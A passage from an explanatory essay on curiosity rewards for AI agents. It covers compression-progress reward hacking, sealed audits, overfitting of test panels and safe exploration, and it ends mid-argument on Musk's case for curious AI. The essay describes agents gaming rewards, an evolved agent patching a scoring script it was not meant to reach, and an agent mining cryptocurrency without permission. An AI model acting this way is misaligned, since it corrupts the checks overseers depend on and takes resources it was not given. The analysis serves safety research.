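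Schmidhuber doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to either objection, although Looks thanks him for a helpful discussion. The closest is a 2011 interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, in which he was asked whether researchers should first learn to make AI provably friendly. He answered that attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist seem doomed. He said that once somebody publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, users will give it many different goals, and the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good. His answer covers who chooses an AI's goal but not what an AI would do with the goal he had recommended.

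Herrmann and Schmidhuber's 2026 theory is still based on compression progress. They want a system that generates its own data and learns from them in a continuing cycle, without people filtering the data. Nobody would then check whether the data were encrypted zeros.

### What the other measures would reward

The published objections concern compression progress. For the other measures, we can only reason from the definitions.

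Information gain is harder to manufacture, at least for the ideal Bayesian agent. That agent can try every key, so it can't learn more than 256 bits from the stream and the key together. If it chooses the key by flipping a fair coin, it learns nothing. It does best by collecting facts that are already fixed but still unknown to it, like the wallpaper in the endless hotel. A real agent can't try every key, so its estimate of information gain might still jump when the key arrives.

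An agent rewarded for logical depth would run long computations whether or not they were useful. By the slow growth law, it can't produce a deep object quickly, so it has to run a long computation or find an object that is already deep. But a long computation can have a shallow output. If a computer counts to a trillion and prints "done", the output isn't deep, because a short program can print the same word at once. A cellular automaton with plenty of memory would be a better choice. A weather simulation might be just as good, but the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

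Suppose the agent has T steps, each step of computing adds one unit of depth, and it earns the depth of the finished result for every step it spends looking at it. If it computes for s steps and looks for the rest, it earns

total reward = s × (T − s)

This is highest when s is half of T. With a million steps, the agent computes for 500,000, observes the result for the other 500,000 and earns 250 billion units. A computer twice as fast would double that. If the designer instead rewards depth relative to the agent's memory, continuing to observe the same result earns nothing, so the agent has to keep computing new ones. In both cases the computation is harmless, but the agent benefits from more hardware, memory and energy.

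An agent can gain very little by maximising effective complexity if models can use unlimited computing time. By the theorem of Ay and colleagues, almost anything a physical process could make scores at most roughly the number of bits needed to write down its compressed length, plus overhead. Doubling the compressed length raises that limit by about one bit. An agent could get close to the limit with a very long record of coin flips, so one determined to maximise its score might still keep collecting noise.

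A practical estimate would reward intricate, arbitrary structure instead. For example, a wallpaper might contain a million motifs in random order, each drawn from a set of 1,000 random 100-bit patterns. Recording every motif in full takes 100 million bits. Listing the 1,000 patterns once takes 100,000 bits, and identifying which one appears at each position takes about 10 bits per position, so the total drops to about 10.1 million.

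Under the exact definition, the wall's effective complexity is low, even though the list of motifs looks like structure. The definition allows the model "any wall made from 1,000 random motifs", which is very short and leaves the choice of motifs among the random details. An estimate based on a neural network's loss curve would be much higher. The loss falls from about 100 bits per motif to about 10 as the network learns the list. If the network needed to see each motif only once, the area under the curve would be about 90,000 bits. With 2,000 motifs, the estimate would nearly double.

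An agent rewarded for this estimate would therefore design walls with as many arbitrary motifs as the network could learn, since their meaning would not affect the reward. A library of real languages might also score well, but arbitrary motifs are much easier to produce in bulk.

### Strong optimisers and present-day agents

Arbital describes Schmidhuber's mistake in general terms. A programmer has a formula U for the agent to maximise and a private standard V for what is good. Among the plans the programmer thinks of, the one with the highest U, such as doing art and science, is also good by V. But the agent searches a larger set of plans and finds one with a higher U and a much lower V. People tend to overlook such plans because they look for normal plans that they would like.

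Testing may not reveal the problem, because during development the agent may be too weak to find or carry out the bad plan, so it does what the programmer expected. MIRI compares relying on such tests to drawing balls from one barrel to find out what is in another. In the same talk, Yudkowsky says all these predicted difficulties depend on how capable the AI is.

The encryption device therefore has little bearing on the curious agents in the earlier experiments. An agent that can only walk around a maze has nothing to build a device from. Its network also learns through many small changes to its weights, so it couldn't use a revealed key to decode a billion bits.

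A language model that writes and runs programs, by contrast, could build the device in a few lines of code. The scheme remains hypothetical mainly because the curiosity bonuses for language models described earlier depend on improbable words or on progress in tasks, not on how many bits the model saves when it compresses everything it has seen. If designers introduced a reward for compression, training could lead the agent to the scheme in small steps. It might first earn reward for unpacking a compressed archive, and then for opening a locked file with a password from somebody's email. The reward for using a stranger's password can be as large as for using the agent's own key, so an agent that hasn't yet thought of the device could do more damage than one that has.

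The thought experiments also don't prove that every simple reward has a bad maximum. Arbital argues for something close to this by comparing the search for a simple formula that captures human values to the search for a 1,000-byte program that prints *Hamlet*. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that maximising any short formula would produce the best outcome for people. But for curiosity to be safe, the highest-scoring behaviour only has to be harmless, and a worthless activity like decoding zeros could qualify if the agent would stop after a small amount of it.

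An agent may keep working even if its total reward is capped. In an example from MIRI, a robot gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It can never score more than 1, but it can always make slightly more certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring. An agent with a capped curiosity reward could likewise keep building and guarding spare devices in case it had miscounted its bits.

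## Can the reward be paid only for real learning?

The device that encrypts zeros earns a huge reward because the agent supplies the data that determine its score. In June 2026, Mittal and Gupta proposed measuring compression progress on a sealed audit instead. This is a fixed set of test data that the agent can't choose, change or inspect. The agent can study whatever it likes, but it earns a reward only if this makes it better at predicting the audit data.

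### Total reward equals total improvement

The audit loss, E, is the average number of bits that the agent's model needs to encode each item in the audit. After each step of learning, the agent receives

reward = E(model before the step) − E(model after the step)

If the step made the model worse, the reward is negative. Suppose the audit loss starts at 3.0 bits and goes to 2.4, then 2.6, then 1.9. The rewards are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.7, which add up to 1.1, exactly the difference between 3.0 and 1.9. Each loss in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum:

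total reward = E(first model) − E(last model)

The agent therefore can't keep collecting reward while its audit loss stays the same. If it discounts later rewards, its total reward is the first loss minus a weighted average of all later losses, so a lower loss at any later point still raises the total.

The sealed audit also removes the agent's incentive to delay learning, which we saw in ordinary compression progress. Audit loss is averaged per item, so correcting the false belief about the fair coin earns 0.74 bits whether the agent does it after 100 flips or 10,000.

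### What a finite panel can prove

The audit stands for a larger body of questions, but the designer can only test the agent on a sample of them, the panel. A model may do better on the panel than on the other questions by luck. Let Δ be the largest difference between panel loss and true loss for any model the agent could become. Mittal and Gupta prove that

total reward on the panel ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

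The panel can overstate the first model's loss by at most Δ and understate the last model's loss by at most Δ. Errors in between cancel along with the losses, so the limit does not depend on the number of steps.

For N possible models, losses between 0 and R, and a panel of n random items, a standard formula gives a value of Δ that holds with probability 1 − δ:

Δ = R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 possible models, a maximum loss of 10 bits and 10,000 items, Δ is about 0.23 bits at 95% confidence. Luck can then add at most 0.46 bits to the agent's lifetime reward.

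A small neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. For this network, the formula gives a Δ of about 333 bits. Since no loss can exceed 10, the bound rules out nothing. The designer would need a panel of about 4.4 billion items to bring Δ down to half a bit. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee is empty when a network has too many possible settings for the size of the panel. When they measured the deviation for limited sets of predictors, it matched the theory, roughly halving each time the panel quadrupled in size.

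### Why noise stops paying

Mittal and Gupta also prove an upper limit on the total reward. No model's average loss can fall below the entropy of the answers, given the information the model has to work with, so

total reward ≤ E(first model) − entropy of the answers

The entropy is a floor on the agent's expected prediction loss, so it limits the reward. If the audit consists of flips of the bent coin and the agent starts out assuming even odds, it can earn at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. With a fair coin, it can earn nothing. The proof checker Lean has verified this theorem, along with the telescoping sum and the 2Δ bound.

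Noise outside the audit can affect the reward only by changing how the model predicts what is in the audit. Watching static might change the network's weights and lower the audit loss by accident, but the agent gives back the reward if the next change raises the loss. The reward therefore passes the noise test over the agent's lifetime, although the agent can still earn a little by chance on single steps.

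A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose a forecaster picks the right one of two outcomes nine times in ten but always reports 60% confidence. Its loss is about 0.80 bits per forecast. If it learns to report 90% instead, the loss falls to 0.47 bits, and it earns a reward of 0.33 bits without changing its picks. The forecaster has learned something real about its own reliability, but a designer who expected better picks would not get them.

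### Forgetting and relearning

Replacing negative rewards with zero, called clipping, breaks the guarantee, though a programmer might do it to avoid punishing the agent for temporary setbacks. If the audit loss alternates between 2.0 and 1.5 bits, the agent earns 0.5 bits for each drop and loses nothing for each rise. Over 2,000 steps, it earns 500 bits without learning anything. If negative rewards were kept, the total would be zero.

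A neural network can forget easily, for example by training on wrong answers. In Mittal and Gupta's test of cycles of forgetting and relearning, the signed rewards added up to the true change, −0.07, while the clipped rewards added up to 1.42.

A simulated bicycle did much the same thing in 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that aren't differences in a potential. The signed audit reward is a difference in a potential, where the potential is minus the audit loss.

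Changing the audit can bring the cycles back. Suppose the panel covers arithmetic in January, geometry in February and arithmetic again in March. An agent that expects this should put off learning geometry until February, because learning it early would lower February's starting loss and therefore February's reward. It can also forget arithmetic in February without penalty, then earn the same reward again by relearning it in March.

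### Scoring the agent on its own data

Even with signed rewards, an agent can earn reward without making overall progress if it is scored only on what it is currently studying. A student might forget Spanish while learning French, then forget French while relearning Spanish. Each month, the loss on the current language falls from 2.0 bits to 1.5, while the loss on the other rises from 1.5 to 2.0. The student would earn 0.5 bits every month forever if scored only on the current language, but zero if scored on both.

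When Mittal and Gupta compared the two ways of scoring, progress on the agent's own data added up to between 29 and 30, while progress on the sealed audit was between 0.72 and 0.74. Scoring on the agent's own data therefore overstated its progress about 40-fold. With the most heavily biased data, the agent's audit performance got slightly worse. The size of the gap depends on the set-up, but Learning Progress Monitoring could overstate progress too, because Hou and colleagues also score the model on the agent's latest observations.

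In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) identified a related bias. Their program chose which tasks a network practised, and one version rewarded the drop in loss on the example the network had just trained on. They showed that this reward is, on average, the true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the network's gradients. Among tasks that teach the network equally well, the program therefore favours the one with the most variable gradients. Testing on a second example from the same task removes the bias but makes each measurement noisier.

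### Learning the panel by heart

An agent could also improve on the panel without improving at the subject. In an extreme case, Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel, and it appeared to improve by about 2.4 even though it got worse on fresh data.

An agent that never sees the questions can still exploit its scores. If 1,000 people guess at random on a test with 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will typically get about 66 right. That person will seem skilled to anyone who sees only the top score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes testing many predictors on the same data and reporting the best as a well-known cause of overfitting.

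Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker that saw only its exact score after each attempt. On a small panel, it exceeded the limit of 2Δ in all 20 runs. This shows that the panel was too small to cover every model the attacker could produce, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The attacker failed in every run when the researchers rounded the scores, tested it on a fresh sample each time or released only one score.

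A coding agent ran into the same problem in *cua-speedrun* (2026). It had to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from the model's results on 32 of them. It tuned its method on six models, and the average error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which was not used for tuning, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Many developers reuse test data without such dramatic effects. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much developers gain by choosing training settings based on test results. The gain was real, but in 20 of the 24 main comparisons it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On two image benchmarks, the test data and a separate validation set led to the same choice in more than 40% of runs. However, each run compared only 30 randomly chosen settings,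 so it optimized for the test score far less than an agent rewarded for that score would.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight datasets. The agents tried to improve their scores over as many as several hundred attempts, seeing only a score each time. The models' results on the data reused for scoring stayed close to their results on untouched data. But when the researchers gave the agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on those examples than on untouched data. Many of the agents had trained on the examples.

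Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agent only whether each new model beat its previous best. The agents did as well as those that saw exact scores, and the short answers partly solve the problem of large networks. If an agent submits 50 models and the last one accepted is its seventh record, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to that point. The panel can influence the model only through those answers, so 14 million replaces 2^32,000,000 in the formula for Δ. With 5,000 items, the panel accuracy is then within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence, however large the network. But the agent gets at most 50 yes-or-no answers, which is much less feedback than a reward for every step of learning.

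*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) lists Mittal and Gupta's method among other sealed audits and takes a similar approach for programs that modify themselves. Its approach reveals only whether a change passed, and divides the allowed risk of error among all possible histories of decisions. Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of Mittal and Gupta's proposal.

### How much better did the agent learn?

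Mittal and Gupta tested the audit reward on puzzles in which a model has to turn one grid into another. Of the 32 puzzle families, 24 had a rule the model could learn and 8 had random data. At each of 5,000 training steps, a scheduler used the reward to choose which family to practise. They used the same scheduler for every reward and repeated each test with 20 random seeds. They measured accuracy as the share of "active" grid cells that the model filled in correctly.

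| How the program chose puzzles | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows which families are learnable | 0.391 | 0% |
| Audit reward | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Each family in turn | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| ICM | about 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The audit reward clearly beat prediction error, which led the agent to spend half of its training on noise. It also beat ICM in all 20 runs and RND in 17.

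Its lead over uniform sampling was only 0.011, or about one extra correct cell in 90. Uniform sampling and taking each family in turn are nearly the same method, yet they differed by 0.005. The test also left little room for a larger lead, since even the oracle beat uniform sampling by only 0.015. Graves and colleagues also found uniform sampling to be "a surprisingly strong benchmark", possibly because the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its training anyway.

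Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead in accuracy is narrow and put more weight on the reduction in time spent on noise. But 21.9% is only about three points below chance, and the program spent less time on noise with ICM than with the audit reward. ICM's low accuracy shows that avoiding noise isn't enough, because the program must also divide its time well among the learnable puzzles.

The scheduler can respond strongly to a reward, since using prediction error as the reward doubled the share of noise. It probably responded weakly here because one training step changes the audit loss very little, which makes it hard to identify which family helped. The theorem limits the total reward the agent can get from noise, but it doesn't help the agent find something better.

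### What the seal costs

A sealed audit permanently limits the total curiosity reward an agent can earn. If the audit loss starts at 3 bits and the entropy floor is 1 bit, the agent can earn at most 2 bits over its whole life. An agent near the floor has almost no reason to explore anything new.

The agent earns no reward for discoveries outside the audit. If the panel covers chemistry and the agent discovers an unknown species of fish, its reward is zero unless that discovery improves its predictions about chemistry. The designer therefore has to know in advance what is worth discovering, or at least what kind of question a worthwhile discovery would help answer. But the agent also has no reason to study the endless hotel's wallpaper. A well-chosen panel can help an agent pass the relevance test because people have decided what counts as relevant.

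The audit can also bring back the sparse rewards that curiosity was meant to overcome. In the joystick example, the robot had to discover the joystick before it could push the ball. If the audit covers only the ball's movement, the robot gets no reward for playing with the joystick until it happens to move the ball with the crane. Graves and colleagues tested a reward for progress on fresh examples of the final task, which is close to an audit. They warn that early in training a network can't improve on a difficult target and needs easier tasks first. This reward still did somewhat better than uniform sampling in a test where a network had to copy long sequences repeatedly. Across all their tests, however, Graves and colleagues concluded that progress "is best assessed on a local, rather than global basis", the opposite of a sealed audit. Mittal and Gupta partly accept the problem, since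 they recommend that a separate scheduler handle exploration.

Even a relevant panel can miss part of what people value. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines tests with a time limit. Suppose each new version of a program solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve two tasks that used to take it longer than the limit. After ten rounds, its timed score is ten points higher, but the total number of tasks it can solve is ten lower. A signed reward based on the timed score would still telescope, but it would measure the wrong quantity. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit.

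### Does it stop the encryption device?

An agent can't gain from the encrypt-and-reveal scheme while the audit stays sealed. Decoding a billion zeros saves a billion bits in the agent's own record, but doesn't help it predict anything on the panel. Building more devices doesn't help either, because their output never enters the audit.

The most rewarding way to cheat is then to attack the audit itself. An agent could steal the questions, replace them with easy ones or change the program that calculates the loss, much as the reward-seeker used the delusion box to set its own reward signal. Mittal and Gupta's theorems assume that the agent can't do any of this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, lists a case in which an evolved agent patched a scoring script it wasn't supposed to be able to reach. Protecting the audit is a computer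 security problem that gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

An honest agent can also have a reason to gather resources. Its loss may approach the entropy floor without ever reaching it, so more data and computing power could always earn it slightly more reward. The remaining reward shrinks towards zero, unlike the billion bits from each round with the encryption device, so a small penalty for using resources could eventually outweigh it. But the designer has to add that penalty, because the audit doesn't include one.

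Mittal and Gupta describe their contribution as "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee". They write that the bounds don't establish that the audit covers everything its users care about, or that an agent satisfying the bounds is safe. They see the main risk to society as the false reassurance that could result from using the reward without meeting its conditions. Even when all the conditions hold, the reward depends only on what the agent has learned, not how. If the audit covers chemistry, the agent can earn as much reward from blowing up a laboratory as from reading about the same reaction in a textbook.

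## How dangerous is exploration itself?

Even if a reward measured learning perfectly, an agent could do damage while earning it. The agent could undo some of that damage later, but if it learns by trial and error, it may discover which damage is permanent only after causing it.

### Traps

A trap is a state, or group of states, that an agent can enter but never leave, as when a robot drives off a pier. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake given enough time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

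A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the danger of exploration. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to indicate which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by acting and can act only once. If it thinks both outcomes are equally likely, it gains 1 bit of information either way, so a curiosity reward based on information gain is the same for both outcomes.

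An ideal information-seeker avoids the traps it expects, but only to protect its own learning. If it expects to learn another 100 bits over its lifetime, an experiment with a 10% chance of destroying the agent is worth doing only if it yields more than 10 bits. But if the experiment would instead destroy somebody's house and leave the agent able to learn as before, the agent would do it for even a single bit.

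### An agent that tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a guarantee of eventual success requires a dangerous amount of exploration. Their agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent's value is a weighted average of its expected future rewards that favours the near future. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer program could simulate, its value approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no agent could do better from there.

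Their theorem needs one assumption about the true world, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent can still receive perfect rewards occasionally, but it can never permanently secure near-perfect reward. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability.

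The proof works by imagining a world in which one more try would have paid off.

1. Suppose the agent keeps passing a red button but presses it only 99 times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the hundredth press, after which it pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that press, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way.
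4. In the second world, one more press would raise its value to 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. The same argument applies to any plan of fixed length in any situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

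The agent survives only if it eventually loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because losing all those opportunities would take away much of an advanced agent's freedom to act in the real world. They compare it to being in a mental hospital where patients can't have pens.

The theorem also covers events other than the agent's own destruction, such as the poisoning of a reservoir, as long as the event would show up in the agent's record of actions and observations. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long the event could take to happen, so it might take longer than any real machine would last.

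### Which agents explore that much

The theorem covers two agents that explore to gain information, BayesExp, described earlier, and Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It also covers an agent that repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Cohen and colleagues show that all three try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false. The conclusion is slightly weaker for BayesExp and the hypothesis-picking agent because they are optimal only on average over time. Opportunities for the event may continue for them, but too rarely to make up a fixed share of the agent's lifetime.

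Exploring for information gain helps BayesExp and Inq pass the noise test, but it gives them no protection against traps.

The theorem doesn't apply to pure knowledge-seekers, because they don't pursue reward. It also doesn't apply to practical methods such as RND and Learning Progress Monitoring, because they aren't guaranteed to succeed in every computable world. Both may still be dangerous, but this proof doesn't show whether they are.

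AIXI can escape the dangers of exploration by giving it up. In the paper's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns "forever" a probability of 1/2. Trying the risky action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, more than the safe 0.5, so the agent explores. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good, even if the risky action would start giving rewards at step 200.

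In an online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people can do well without such exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between missing knowledge and risking destruction. Another reader asked why designers shouldn't just use an agent like AIXI. Cohen answered that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, so designers can infer little about how much an agent will explore from the fact that it is optimal in this sense.

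### Slipping into lava

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, measured the danger of exploration in a small grid world. Lava tiles killed the agent and ended the episode, and ice tiles made it slide unpredictably. The agents had no task. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded for information gain discovered more of the grid than any other agent, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava.

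Another agent was rewarded for empowerment, a measure of how much its actions control what happens next. An agent in a room with four unlocked doors to different places has 2 bits of empowerment, and none if the doors are locked. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

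A flawed estimate of learning caused some of the deaths. Mantiuk and colleagues note that, in practice, information gain often failed to distinguish learnable patterns from chance. But even a perfect measure wouldn't remove the danger, because an agent has to step on the ice to learn how slippery it is. The deaths also had little consequence, since the agent could start again.

In language models, the measured harm from too much curiosity is milder, amounting to worse summaries rather than unsafe actions. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model a curiosity bonus on about a fifth of the word fragments it writes. Extending the bonus to all of them cut the quality score on a summarizing task from 0.95 to 0.88 without making the output more varied.

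### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen's advice in the online discussion was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A person or other trusted party should explore instead. The paper's alternative agent, Mentee, works this way. It normally takes the action it expects to earn the most reward, but sometimes hands control to a mentor and learns from what happens.

Mentee uses information gain to decide when to hand over. In slightly simplified form,

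chance of handing over = weighted average, over stretches of m steps, of min(1, η × expected bits / m)

where the expected bits are what Mentee would learn about the world and the mentor by letting the mentor act for m steps, and η is a constant. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If the chance of handing over kept returning to, say, 5%, Mentee would eventually learn more than there was to know, so the chance must fall to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

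Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

In exchange, Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best strategy. If the mentor never visits a distant room full of reward, Mentee may never learn about it. Its exploration is also only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee can still walk into a trap on its own by generalizing wrongly from what it has seen. A designer might instead let the agent explore while a person vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues reply that people avoid many dangerous plans only because those plans are complicated and unfamiliar, so they might not recognize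 the danger if an agent tried one.

Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a similar agent. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap doesn't count as successful just because it then acts as well as the trap allows. The average reward the agent loses per step, compared with the mentor, falls to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help, even in a world with infinitely many states.

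Their agent asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen, so the proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Learning can also be extremely slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the limit on the average loss shrinks roughly like 1/T^(1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

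### Exploring within limits

Other methods let the agent explore but limit the damage it may do. The designer gives every action a harm score, for instance 1 for each collision, and sets a limit on the total. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with a few policies known to stay within the limit. The agent picks the one whose outcome its world model predicts with the least certainty, so this uncertainty works as a curiosity reward. What the agent learns can prove that further policies are safe. For example, a robot that has never driven closer than two metres to a staircase may learn how far it slides when it brakes, and this may show that one metre is safe too.

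Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, check each action as the agent goes along. Their program, SOOPER, has a cautious policy that can take over at any time. It allows an exploratory action only if

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy < budget

Uncertainty attracts the agent, but it also adds a penalty to the pessimistic cost. Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 10, and the agent has used 4. If the predicted further cost is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the agent may go ahead. In a less familiar place where the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

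Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, such as 95%, the agent keeps to its safety budget in every episode of training. However, the budget limits only expected harm, so a budget of 1 permits a 1% chance of an accident that causes 100 units of harm. They assume that the cautious policy is safe, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the designer knows how abruptly the world can respond to a small change.

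As and colleagues report that their method led to significantly fewer violations than earlier methods in simulated tests. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER did better than competing methods on both safety and performance, and they also tested it on real hardware. But neither method protects against a harm that nobody included in the cost function, and a curious agent is especially likely to encounter one.

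### Does curiosity lead to power-seeking?

A curious agent could also harm people by taking control of things they need. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that agents may seek power for its own sake as well as to secure future reward. The paper extends this warning to "an AI scientist pursuing scientific truth purely out of intellectual curiosity".

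Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan.

1. Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.
2. Its objective can include a penalty for the gap between its predicted actions and the optimal ones.
3. A quantity called variational empowerment equals the information that the agent's actions share with their outcomes, minus this gap.
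4. The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, so AIXI maximizes empowerment.
5. Maximizing empowerment amounts to seeking power, and it is part of curiosity.

An earlier paper proved the first step, on the condition that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true world. The third step is algebra based on Hayashi and Takahashi's own definitions. The fourth step doesn't follow. An agent locked in a cell where only one action is possible predicts its own actions perfectly, so the gap is zero, but its actions control nothing, so its empowerment is also zero. Closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment accurate, but it doesn't move the agent to a state where it would have more empowerment.

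In the lava experiment, the agent that sought information roamed the grid and died, while the one that sought empowerment stayed in its corner. This suggests that curiosity and empowerment are different drives, though Hayashi and Takahashi call their results "primarily conceptual".

A curious agent also has a simpler reason to seek power, which is that more resources bring more reward. The encryption device was risky for the same reason. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the general form of this idea. It defines power as the range of outcomes, with their probabilities, that an agent can bring about. If an agent's goals are drawn at random without favouring any outcome, it is more likely to take a path that keeps every option another path offers and adds more, and it is certain to take a path that widens its options in every direction. Gathering free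 information counts as gaining power in the weak sense of never losing any, because the agent can ignore the information and keep all its options.

Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that in these cases, no complete ranking of choices by power can predict what such an agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one to 25%, with the rest sharing what remains. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first path because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and less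 useful for agents in a world of many competing powers.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not do whatever it takes to get power, even if power would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that agents will cause a catastrophe has to show that they would want power enough to disempower humanity for it.

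Thorstad also criticizes a well-known theorem by Turner and colleagues that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay. So either the threat has an easy fix, or counting possible reward assignments poorly predicts what agents do.

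These replies are weaker for an agent moved by curiosity alone. It has no concern for other people to keep it from robbing the bank, and its goal isn't random, so we can ask directly whether more resources would help it learn. Counting sheep would bore it. The endless hotel might satisfy it, at least until it wanted more resources to explore the hotel faster. Thorstad's point applies to curious agents that also have other values, and he argues that language models already understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused.

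An agent's answers in conversation are limited evidence of how it will act when it has tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a language-model agent diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it. The paper attributes this to tool use under reinforcement learning, not to curiosity. The incident is far less serious than disempowering humanity, but it shows that training can produce an agent that takes resources without permission.

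## Would an AI that seeks interesting things protect people?

A curious agent powerful enough to harm people might spare them if it found them interesting. This hope is part of Elon Musk's case for his AI company, xAI, and a few writers have tried to develop a similar idea using logical depth.

### Musk's argument

In July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than a world without people, and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than people. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could easily become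 the opposite.

Musk gave a stronger version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly like this.

1. An agent has to exist to understand the universe, so an agent with that goal would want intelligence to last and spread.
2. It would want many kinds of intelligence, because a few more copies of the same robot add very little.
3. Wiping out humanity would free up only enough resources for a few more robots. It would also destroy information, including how humanity would have developed.

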